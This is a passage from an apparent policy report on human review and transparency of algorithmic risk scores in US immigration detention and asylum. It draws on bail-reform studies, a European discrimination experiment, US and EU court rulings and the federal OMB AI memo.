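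Publishing override rates would let outsiders see whether reviewers ever disagree with a tool. But a single rate can mislead, because it doesn't show whether the overrides made outcomes harsher or more lenient. The RCA's override rate was high in early 2013, and many of those overrides made the outcome harsher. An agency should publish the rate in each direction for each office. It should not set a target, because reviewers can meet one by overriding cases at random. The Dutch guide adds that close monitoring can itself make reviewers less willing to challenge the algorithm.

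Planted test cases measure attention more directly. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and tell screeners whether they caught them. The Dutch guide recommends something similar for algorithms, using deliberately wrong data or outputs that the reviewer should reject. ICE could plant 20 invented files in which the criminal record belongs to someone with a different date of birth. If supervisors caught eight, the agency would know they were missing more than half of a fairly obvious kind of mistake. It would learn less about how well they judge flight risk, because there is no known correct answer to compare their judgments with.

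### Does review keep people locked up for longer?

The main practical objection to human review is that the person is usually in custody while it takes place. If an agency has one reviewer to do the work of six, people who would have been released today based on their score may wait until next week for a signature.

The usual reply is that only adverse outcomes need a full review. Suppose the program recommends release for 42 of the 60 people and detention for 18. If a reviewer spends three minutes checking each release and 45 on each detention, the reviews take 936 minutes, or just under two reviewer-days. Fully reviewing all 60 cases would take 2,700 minutes, and most of the extra time would go to people who were about to be released anyway.

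This works only if the tool recommends release fairly often. If it recommended detention for 54 of the 60, roughly the RCA's rate after June 2017, the full reviews alone would take about five reviewer-days.

Three minutes is enough to look for a serious conviction or an open warrant, though officials may also object that this is not long and that a wrong release can get someone hurt. Auditors can sample the releases later to see what the check missed. Wrong releases are also easier for an agency to find than wrong detentions. The agency will learn of its mistake if someone it releases absconds, but a wrongly detained person has no chance to prove that they would have come to court.

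A deadline would make the agency bear the consequences of understaffing. For example, ICE would have to release a person if no reviewer confirmed the detention within 48 hours. But an agency with too few reviewers might meet the deadline by giving each file eight minutes, so the rule would also need to limit reviewers' workloads.

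## Does human review catch errors in practice?

A reviewer with the whole file, enough time and full authority may still not notice that a tool is wrong. Much of the evidence comes from criminal court judges and experiments with volunteers, so applying it to ICE takes some care.

### What policies ask of reviewers

The 41 policies that Green surveyed take three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Only seven require "meaningful" human involvement, and none defines the term precisely. Green finds three elements in those seven: reviewers can overrule the tool, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on its output.

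He argues that the research gives little reason to expect any of the three to work. People who can overrule a tool often reject good advice and accept bad advice. Explanations can make them trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists after training, and even when people are explicitly told to check the output. For example, London police officers checking matches from a live face recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were.

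A case in Detroit illustrates Green's warning that review can shift blame onto frontline staff. Police arrested a Black man because of a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Similarly, an ICE supervisor could take the blame for a detention that resulted from a scoring table written at headquarters.

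Green also describes how an agency could test how people work with a tool before adopting it. Developers would first study laypeople using the tool in a lab, which is quick and cheap, and then repeat the test with the officials who would use it. The agency would adopt the tool only if the tests showed that it improved people's decisions and that people could supervise it. Green would leave a decision entirely to humans if it requires a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy. Decisions that use the RCA, which is apparently untested, would probably fall into that group.

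### Kentucky: the same score with a new recommendation

A June 2011 change to Kentucky's bail law makes it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. Court staff already used a score to rate each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high, and could tell the judge the rating, usually by phone. The new law kept the score but added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money.

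In 2018, Megan Stevenson studied the reform by tracking decisions over time and found that judges in different parts of the state responded differently, which can widen racial gaps. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) analysed about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, using high-risk defendants as a comparison group because the law made no recommendation about them.

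The recommendation raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%. Judges therefore still required money bail or refused release in about half of the cases where the law recommended otherwise. They could override the recommendation easily, because they only had to give a reason, and "flight risk" was enough. These overrides could only make decisions harsher, since the law never recommended detention.

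Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation.

The new law also required judges to consider the score, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimates that judges had already been considering it in about 81% of cases. Adjusting for this reduces her estimate of the effect on defendants near the cut-off from 7.6 percentage points to 6.2, so most of the effect remains.

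### Virginia: judges with other goals

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied felony sentencing in Virginia. In the early 2000s, the state began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk people out of jail and prison. Judges made the final decision.

Judges paid some attention to the score. People who scored just low enough to be recommended for a sentence without incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people just above the cutoff. But fewer than half of those with that recommendation avoided incarceration. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones, while the total number incarcerated stayed about the same. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

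Many of the lenient overrides were probably deliberate. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants got high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

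Releasing a teenager despite a high risk score is a mistake only if the judge's sole aim is to predict crime. An ICE supervisor who does the same might have misjudged the risk, or might think detention would do the teenager too much harm. Researchers can't tell which by counting overrides.

### Dane County: a randomised trial

The strongest evidence that a reviewer can correct a score comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to grade the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula combines these grades with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court. From 2017 to 2019, court staff calculated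 the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only in even-numbered cases.

The interim data cover 1,891 cases:

| | Judge saw the PSA | Judge did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 948 | 943 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Of these, later missed court | 221 | 218 |
| Of these, appeared | 484 | 487 |

Nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released, but random assignment helps with this problem because the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would appear in court if given a signature bond. If the PSA had helped the judge identify those people, more of the people given signature bonds in the first column would have appeared. About the same number appeared in both groups, so the PSA seems to have spared hardly anyone from unnecessary cash bail.

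*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examined where a judge disagreed with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk-scoring tool. Without seeing the PSA's recommendation, the judge made the choice it recommended in about 70% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement to about 75%. The judge rejected the recommendation in the other 232 cases where it was shown, choosing the more lenient option in 162 of them.

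The judge's error rate was the same with and without the PSA, so the county gained no accuracy from having it. Following the PSA's recommendation every time would have produced more errors than the judge made, particularly by imposing cash bail on people who would have done nothing wrong. In this court, the judge mostly overrode the PSA in favor of release, and on balance the overrides improved on its recommendations.

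Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model deciding alone did worse than the judge. Their paper dates from October 2024, so a current model might do better.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the 2020 analysis covers only one judge, who may have been unusually good. The error rate also gives equal weight to unnecessary cash bail and a missed hearing. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a county considers new crimes or missed hearings harmful enough to justify them.

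Researchers have since run another randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah. According to *Triage Score* (2026), they can see all the information judges had when they decided. That should make it easier to identify what judges knew that the score left out. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family. The PSA used none of this, which may be why the judge could improve on it.

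Judges have corrected tools, and so have child welfare staff. Green cites an evaluation of a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

### What happens when the advice is biased?

In a 2023 experiment, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany would stop a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

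Each participant looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already done a paid task, and a participant earned more by choosing someone who had done it well. One group decided without AI. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The last group saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and mildly favouring Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

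Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. They slightly favoured women without AI, but favoured men with the generic AI. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, but bias by nationality remained.

These effects appeared even though participants often went against the AI. When it graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. If an agency reported a 45% override rate, that would look like proof of independent review, but the tool's bias could still be affecting decisions, and finding out would require comparing outcomes between groups.

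HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar experiment at the University of Washington. Participants picked three of five job candidates to interview. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, but their names and affiliations signalled different races. The researchers simulated the AI's advice to control how biased it was, and the participants' choices tended to reflect that bias.

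### Why reviewers let errors through

ICE officers often overrode recommendations to release people but almost never overrode recommendations to detain them. Automation bias, the usual explanation for why reviewers miss errors, fits this pattern badly, because people who trust a machine too much should accept both kinds of recommendation.

Fear of blame explains that pattern better. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may be in the news the next day, while a wrongful detention goes unnoticed. Judges described this imbalance to Stevenson and Doleac in interviews.

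Albright turns the idea into a simple model in which a judge compares the expected harm to herself from each choice. As a made-up example, suppose she thinks a defendant has a 10% chance of reoffending if released, and that the blame would do her 20 points of harm. The expected harm from releasing him is therefore 2 points. Cash bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, which would do her 2 points of harm, so the expected harm from bail is 1 point and she sets bail.

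Now suppose the law recommends release. If he reoffends, she can say she followed the recommendation, so she loses only 8 points from the blame. She now loses 0.8 points on average by releasing him, so she releases him, even though her estimate of his risk has not changed.

Fear of blame would explain why Kentucky's recommendation had such a large effect even though it gave most judges no new information about defendants. It may also explain why, in Virginia, a separate score for sex offenders was followed by shorter sentences on average, even though the score could only authorise longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. Neither study measured judges' motives directly, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

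Some reviewers trust a score only when it supports what they already want to do. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that the judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. ICE officers may have been doing something similar, since they objected more often to low ratings than to high ones.

The Joint Research Centre experiment is weaker evidence of selective trust than it first appears. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the biased AI more often when it matched their own preferences. But they also found that those preferences affected choices just as much without the AI, so participants may have been choosing the people they would have chosen anyway.

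The effect of workload is harder to isolate. Kentucky judges made each bail decision in a few minutes, and the judges in the four-court study were under pressure to get through many cases with few resources. A hurried judge might accept a recommendation to save time, or might fall back on a habit, such as setting the usual bail. To find out which, researchers would have to vary only the workload.

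Reviewers may also notice a problem and decide it isn't their place to object. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the Joint Research Centre's participants, professionals saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. ICE supervisors might see their role the same way.

### Which remedies have worked?

Training reduces some automation bias but does not eliminate it, according to research that Green cites. Training is unlikely to help a reviewer who already distrusts the score but is afraid to release anyone.

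Explanations have often failed to help reviewers catch an AI's errors. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment could see how much each characteristic, including gender and nationality, raised or lowered an applicant's grade. They were also warned about discrimination, but they followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one. Green cites studies in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at spotting its mistakes. Publishing a formula can still help, because an outside expert with months to study it has a much better chance of finding a mistake than a supervisor with a few minutes.

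Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's suggestions when they were asked for a preliminary decision before seeing them. This supports the Dutch regulator's proposal to have reviewers decide some cases first, though a lab task is much easier to control than a busy detention office.

Requiring a reason for each override is common, but Green listed it among the practices that researchers still needed to evaluate. Kentucky judges had to give reasons and still overrode about half of the recommendations. In an agency where staff are more reluctant to disagree, the same rule could discourage useful overrides. This is a concern about one British immigration tool, because officials have to give reasons only when they disagree with it.

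Participants in the Joint Research Centre study wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers both guidance and data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment tested neither. In detention cases, feedback could cover only people whom supervisors released.

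The most effective remedy in the Joint Research Centre experiment was removing gender and nationality from the AI's inputs. This eliminated the gender gap in the professionals' choices, whereas warning them about the biased AI did not. It also reduced the AI's accuracy in the lending task from about 92% to 85%.

Kentucky also changed behaviour by changing what the tool recommended. If fear of blame is the main problem, an agency may get more releases by officially recommending them than by telling reviewers to think harder. When ICE stopped the RCA from recommending release in June 2017, officers who wanted to release someone lost whatever protection from blame those recommendations had given them.

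### How far does this apply to immigration officers?

The Dane County result probably transfers least well to ICE detention. The judge there had information that the PSA did not use, and did not work for the agency holding the defendant. An ICE supervisor using the RCA saw a summary screen and reported to the people who set detention policy. Kentucky's judges worked in conditions closer to ICE's, deciding in minutes, by phone, without the defendant present.

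Overrides of the RCA are also harder to evaluate than overrides of the PSA. The PSA's designers calculated its weights from past cases, so it is reasonable to ask whether a judge who departs from it does better or worse. ICE has never shown that the RCA predicts anything, so an officer who overrides it might be ignoring useful evidence or noise. A high override rate would be good only if the RCA's recommendations were noise and the officers' own judgment was better.

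ICE officers probably fear blame too, although they answer to supervisors and not to voters. But the RCA's release recommendations might protect them less than similar recommendations protected Kentucky's judges. Kentucky's legislature had publicly asked for more releases, while ICE managers often wanted detention.

ICE could cheaply copy the Dane County trial by hiding the RCA's result from supervisors in odd-numbered cases. It would know within months whether the score was changing custody decisions. Finding out whether the score improved those decisions would take much longer, because many immigration cases last for years.

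## Why ban systems that cannot be explained or challenged?

Even a reviewer with plenty of time and full authority can't find a mistake in a formula they aren't allowed to see. This is why some courts and campaigners want to keep opaque systems out of government decisions altogether.

### Where opacity comes from

Secrecy is the simplest source of opacity. The RCA was a sum that anyone could do by hand, but while DHS withheld the scoring rules, nobody outside the department could check it, and it was as opaque to the people it scored as a complex neural network. The 2017 changes are still known only in outline.

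Complexity is a different problem. A trained model may combine thousands of inputs in ways that its own developers can't put into words. Even if it were published, reading it wouldn't show the student from the first section why it rated her a high risk. But a complex model can be partly explained, because anyone who can run it can change one fact at a time and see how the result changes. If adding an address to her file moves her rating from high risk to medium, she has learned something she can use, even if nobody can tell her why the address counts for so much.

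A tool can also influence a decision through so many steps that nobody can say what it contributed. For example, it flags a case, the officer asks harder questions, the answers contain a contradiction, and the refusal cites the contradiction. Even if all the code were public, the refusal would not show whether the officer would have found the contradiction without the flag.

Publishing the rules deals with secrecy but does little about the other two problems. An agency could measure influence that is spread over many steps by hiding the flag in a random half of cases, as Dane County did with its bail score, and comparing the decisions.

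### A flag that the applicant never hears about

Asylum Text Analytics, the USCIS program that looks for copied stories in asylum applications, is opaque in all three ways. USCIS has not published its threshold for a match, the program uses machine learning, and it flags applications long before the decision. Mackler reports that USCIS does not tell applicants when the program has flagged them, and that officers need special authorization to raise its findings in an interview. USCIS also expanded the program nationwide before anyone had approved the privacy assessment that federal law requires.

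Suppose the student had applied for asylum before her arrest. Her translator has worked for dozens of people from the same town and describes police raids in the same few sentences each time, so the program flags her. The flag makes the officer suspicious, and he questions her for three hours about dates. She mixes up two of them, and he decides she is not credible. The written decision mentions the dates but not the flag. If the officer had shown her the matching sentences, she could have explained about the translator in a minute.

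According to Mao and colleagues, a finding of fraud can lead to deportation or a lifetime bar from the United States, and immigration fraud is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. They add that plagiarism detection software used in schools has wrongly flagged non-native English speakers. This is a reason to test the USCIS program for the same fault, but it does not show that the program has it, because the evidence comes from other tools.

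USCIS may have sensible reasons for its rules, since knowing which sentences gave a client away would help people who sell invented stories. The need for authorization may even protect some applicants, if it stops officers from presenting a raw match as proof. But an officer who has seen a flag and can't mention it still has the suspicion, and has lost the easiest way to check whether it is justified.

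### The argument for a ban

The legal argument for banning opaque systems in detention has four steps:

1. The government needs a reason to detain a particular person.

2. That person, and then a reviewer or a court, must be able to test the reason.

3. Nobody can test a reason that is hidden inside a tool.

4. A decision that rests on an opaque tool is therefore unlawful, however accurate the tool is.

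In the United States, the argument for a ban is based on due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Guirguis cites Supreme Court language that extends this right to immigrants who have entered the country, even illegally. People stopped at the border have less protection.

Courts mostly decide how much procedure someone is due by using the Supreme Court's test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost. The core of due process is notice of the case against you and a chance to answer it.

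It is well established that officials need a reason to detain someone when they have a choice, as in ordinary bond cases. When detention is mandatory, the government's reason is that the person belongs to a category, so a ban on opaque scores would change very little.

Because people have a right to a hearing, they need to be able to test the reason for a decision. A woman who is told only that she is a "flight risk" doesn't know whether to bring her lease, her school records or her aunt to the hearing.

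The claim that nobody can test a hidden reason is too strong. It holds when the output carries real weight and no later decision-maker starts again from the evidence. An immigration judge at a bond hearing, however, decides afresh from the facts and has never received the RCA's result. A judge who hears about the aunt's flat can release the student without anyone examining the formula. But she may have spent weeks in custody by then, and many detainees get no bond hearing at all.

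The conclusion is hard to reconcile with *Mathews*, which has judges weigh the risk of a mistake, because a tool that hardly ever erred would need fewer safeguards. The best reply is that average accuracy doesn't help someone whose file contains another person's conviction. Even if a tool is right about 95 people in 100, to show that she is one of the other five she needs to see what information it used. This reply supports a right to see the facts and how much they counted, but it doesn't always require disclosing the whole formula.

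*Mathews* is a balancing test, but it still makes ICE's old practice hard to defend. The person stood to lose their liberty, nobody had measured how often the RCA was wrong, and the extra safeguard would only have required giving the person a printout of the score.

### Two American rulings that point different ways

The clearest American ruling against a secret score concerned teachers in Houston. From 2011 to 2015, the school district rated them with a program from the software company SAS that compared their students' progress on standardized tests with the state average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective. SAS treated the program as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which never checked the scores.

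The teachers' union sued. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the union's expert could not reproduce the scores, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher would. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a score after finding a mistake. Teachers facing dismissal have a right to be told the reason "in sufficient detail" to show any error, and the judge found ample evidence for the union's claim that the district wasn't giving them that detail.

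The judge separated the question of whether SAS had calculated a score correctly, by its own method and with the right data, from the question of whether the score measured good teaching. The teachers could win on the first without proving anything about the second, which is close to saying that a secret score is unfair however good the method. According to a passage quoted in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017), if an agency makes high-stakes employment decisions with secret algorithms that deny due process, the court should overturn the policy.

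The ruling has limits as a precedent because it binds no other court and only allowed the union's claim to go to trial. The district settled before trial that October and agreed to stop using the scores, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). Still, it would be odd if detainees had a weaker right to check the scores used to keep them locked up than teachers had to check the scores used to dismiss them.

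In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis, even though the company behind it would not reveal how it weighted the answers used to calculate the score. The court found no due process violation because Loomis could check the facts that went into the score and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It required future scores to come with written warnings, including that the formula was secret and that some studies had questioned whether it overrated the risk from minority offenders.

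*Loomis* gives defenders of detention scores less support than it seems to. RCA detainees never got a copy of the result. Officers almost never rejected a recommendation to detain, so it is hard to call the score one factor among many. The Wisconsin court also said that judges must not use the score in that case to decide whether to imprison someone, but detention scores are used to decide whether to lock someone up.

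The warnings are the weakest part of the ruling. A judge who is told that a score may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders, but not by how much, can't correct for the error. In the European hiring and lending experiment described in the previous section, professionals who had been warned about a discriminatory AI followed it as readily as a fair one.

### European courts and the right to check

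The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It combined up to 17 categories of data from different agencies and produced "risk reports" on people who might be worth investigating. In a case brought by civil society groups, the government told The Hague District Court (2020) that SyRI only compared existing facts using a simple decision tree.

The court could not tell whether that was true, because the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, saying that people might change their behaviour if they knew them. The government also had no duty to tell people that a risk report named them, although the report could stay on a register for two years and police could ask about it. The court found that a report significantly affected a person's private life, even though no official could penalize someone based on a report alone.

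The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, according to the court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. If the government was telling the truth when it described SyRI as a simple tool, SyRI failed in court largely because nobody could verify that description.

The Dutch legal blog Rechtenadvies (2020) points out that the court condemned the legislation but did not forbid the tools themselves, so the government could in principle have tried again with a better law. That seems right, and it means the judgment sets a condition on using risk models more than it bans them.

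The Court of Justice of the European Union came closer to banning a technology in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Under an EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking details to a national unit, which compares them with watchlists and with "pre-determined" criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court held that "pre-determined" rules out machine learning that can change its own criteria or their weights without human review. It added that it might be impossible to understand why such a system flagged someone. Officials then could not properly check the match, and the passenger could not effectively challenge it in court.

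The last step of the argument for a ban comes from the EU's highest court, which based its decision on whether people could check a system rather than on how accurate it was. Human checks in 2018 and 2019 had shown that at least five in six of the people flagged by the existing automated screening were wrong matches. The Court still accepted that screening, on condition that a person reviews every match by clear criteria, keeps records, and passes nobody on to the police without reasonable suspicion. It excluded a technology that people might be unable to check, without asking whether that technology made fewer mistakes.

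Two other conditions would have changed the RCA. The criteria must include facts in a person's favour as well as facts against them, but in 2015 ICE dropped most of the credit it had given for ties to the community. If a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applies them, and the passenger must be able to do the same unless state security is at stake.

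The Court was interpreting one word in one directive, so the ruling is not a general ban on machine learning in immigration. Its wording also covers only systems that change themselves, so a model whose weights the developers freeze after training might escape it, even though a frozen model can be just as hard to understand. The Court also ruled out extending this passenger screening to travel within the EU as a way to combat illegal immigration, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-817/19*.

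In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what counts as an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a bad risk. The credit company told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, that information suggested she was creditworthy, which contradicted the rating.

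The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The explanation must describe the method the company actually applied, in terms the person can understand. A complex formula is not enough, and the company cannot refuse to explain a calculation because it is complex. For a score like CK's, it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person can see.

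For detention, the main gap in the GDPR's right to an explanation is that it covers only people who face automated decisions under Article 22. An agency could reply that an officer made the decision, though the *SCHUFA* ruling makes that argument harder when officers nearly always follow the score. The EU's AI Act also provides a separate right to an explanation.

### Four objections

Human judgment is opaque too, but the law still requires officers to give testable reasons, and there is no obvious case for excusing software. Guirguis, who worries about AI in asylum cases, accepts that two officers can read the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. An officer who distrusts a man's manner may write "insufficient ties" and believe it. But a lawyer can question the officer's reasons, and a judge can reject them if the facts don't support them. A ban on unexplained scores would achieve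 little if an officer's unexplained hunch could still justify detention.

Governments also say that disclosure helps people cheat, and sometimes they are right. Anyone who knows that a tool checks for copied stories can reword one. Other facts are hard to fake, such as a conviction or eight years at one address. If publishing the RCA's points had led people to find a lawyer and a settled home, ICE would have had little reason to object. For tools that people can easily cheat, the *Ligue* compromise is reasonable. The agency explains in general terms how the tool works, and a court sees the details. But the applicant, who doesn't see them, may know an innocent explanation that the judge doesn't, such as a translator who reuses her sentences.

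The most serious objection to a ban is that it may rule out the more accurate tool. Suppose a published points score and an opaque model would identify the same number of absconders, but the points score would wrongly flag 270 people in 1,000 and the model only 220. If ICE detained everyone flagged, banning the model would mean detaining 50 more people per 1,000 who would have come to court, although they could be given a clear explanation of why they were detained.

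It is unclear how often anyone would face that choice. Dressel and Farid found that two facts about a defendant predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which suggests that a simple formula can be nearly as accurate as an opaque model. More capable models may have widened the gap in accuracy since then. But ICE could hardly show that an opaque model was better at choosing whom to detain, because it doesn't know what detained people would have done if released. It would be fair to make an agency prove a large advantage before asking for an exception. An agency could also use the opaque model only to support release.

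Perhaps it is enough to explain a decision afterward, without limiting the kind of tool used. The student's explanation might read: "With an address on file, your score would have been +2, which is still high. With an address and family support, it would have been 0, which is medium." She would then know what to bring to her hearing. A similar explanation could have exposed ICE's mistake about protection orders. A lawyer who learned that the order had triggered mandatory detention could have looked up the law and found that such an order doesn't require it.

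But explanations of single cases don't reveal everything. Nobody could have learned from one file that the RCA scored drunk driving the same as homicide. Explanations of complex models can also be wrong. Some explanation software builds a simpler model that imitates the complex one, and the imitation may fail in the case at issue. A language model can write a fluent reason that has nothing to do with how it produced its output. The Court's insistence on the method "actually applied" should exclude both kinds of explanation, if someone can check.

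### What a ban could look like

A legislature could ban a whole technology, forbid the use of any tool without an explanation, or let officials use a tool but exclude its output as evidence against the person.

| Form of ban | Effect on the RCA | Effect on Asylum Text Analytics | How an agency could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on machine learning | None, because it is a points score | USCIS would have to stop using it | Use a secret points score |
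| No use without an explanation | ICE would have to give people their points and the facts behind them | USCIS would have to show applicants the matching passages | Give vague explanations |
| Output excluded as evidence | Officers would have to justify detention from other facts | Very little, because a refusal need not mention the flag | Use the output to choose whom to investigate, then cite what turns up |

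A ban on a particular technology, such as machine learning, is the easiest rule to enforce, but it would not cover the best-documented opaque score in immigration detention, which did not use machine learning. Such a ban makes most sense for systems that keep updating themselves. If a system's weights change between the arrest and the hearing, and nobody saved a copy of the earlier ones, nobody can explain the score it gave at the time of the arrest.

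Excluding a tool's output as evidence works well in a bond hearing, where a judge can decide without the score. It works badly for tools used earlier in a case. The student's asylum officer, for example, could have fully complied with such a rule without helping the student.

A rule against using a system without explaining its results fits the rulings best. The SyRI and Houston cases depended on whether anyone could check the result, and neither court objected to calculation itself. To cover tools like the asylum program, the rule would have to require agencies to tell people about a flag before the decision, and let a court decide any claim that this would endanger security. It would also need a penalty. For example, if ICE had not handed over the score and the facts behind it by the bond hearing, the judge could disregard the score and require ICE to prove the flight risk with other evidence.

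## What do United States rules require?

Federal rules in the United States require agencies to test and supervise some of their AI, but they don't ban opaque systems or stop officials from using a risk score to justify detention. The main rule is memorandum M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), as the memo is titled, replaced a Biden-era memo but kept its basic approach of requiring minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI.

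### When does AI count as high-impact?

OMB treats AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The word "a" means that a decision can have more than one principal basis. If an officer detains a man because of both his flight-risk score and his criminal record, the score can still qualify. This test is easier to meet than one that requires the output to be the sole basis for the decision.

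A tool can still count as high-impact if an officer checks its output. In the memo's words, "A high-impact determination is possible whether there is or is not human oversight".

OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact. One entry covers risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking access to the country, including those related to immigration, asylum or detention. Another covers law enforcement tools that produce risk assessments about individuals. To rebut the presumption, an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the tool doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. The agency must then publish a summary of that decision and the reason for it.

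The presumption is weaker than it looks because the sentence introducing the list applies it to AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". Read literally, this means an agency must accept that the AI is a principal basis, the most contested part of the definition, before the presumption applies. A footnote adds that AI can be part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the result.

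### The seven safeguards

The table compares OMB's seven minimum practices with what DHS reported about the Hurricane Score in the inventory it published in January 2026. The score is ICE's estimate of who would abscond from electronic monitoring.

| Practice | What the agency must do | DHS's entry for the Hurricane Score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the tool against expected real-world outcomes | Yes |
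| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, with an independent review | Yes, reviewed by the chief AI officer |
| Monitoring | Keep checking for harm and for changes in performance | Yes |
| Training | Teach staff to interpret the output and act on it | Yes |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Fail-safe "not applicable" |
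| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | No appeal |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, "where appropriate" | Usability testing |

Outsiders can learn little from a form like this, because DHS could answer "yes" to a question about testing without publishing an error rate. The reviewer only has to be someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool. For the Hurricane Score, the reviewer was the chief AI officer, whose job under the same memo includes promoting AI.

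None of the seven practices requires an agency to tell people that it used AI in their case. *Five Findings from an Analysis* (Shah, 2025) reports that DHS would not give the Hurricane Score to the person it rated or to their lawyer. Even if DHS had offered an appeal, few people would have known they had a score to appeal.

The memo also allows opaque systems. An agency that can't see a vendor's code, model or data may test the tool by sending it queries and looking at the answers. This is better than no test, but a secret program like the one Houston used to rate its teachers could pass.

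Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, and after that they had to stop using any high-impact tool that fell short. There are two exceptions:

- A waiver. The chief AI officer can drop a safeguard if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary, a duty that Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* identifies as new.

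- A pilot. A trial of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt out "when possible", and the agency should still apply the safeguards "where practicable".

An agency that decides a tool isn't high-impact in the first place needs neither exception.

### Did DHS ban predictions of behaviour?

DHS adopted its own rule, Directive 139-08, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It forbids staff to rely on AI output as the sole basis for enforcement action or for denying government benefits, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. The fuller list in CDO Magazine includes arrests, searches and seizures but not detention, though a rule that covers arrests presumably also covers the custody that follows.

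This ban is easy to satisfy. A supervisor who always follows the score but signs each form can say that the score was never the sole basis.

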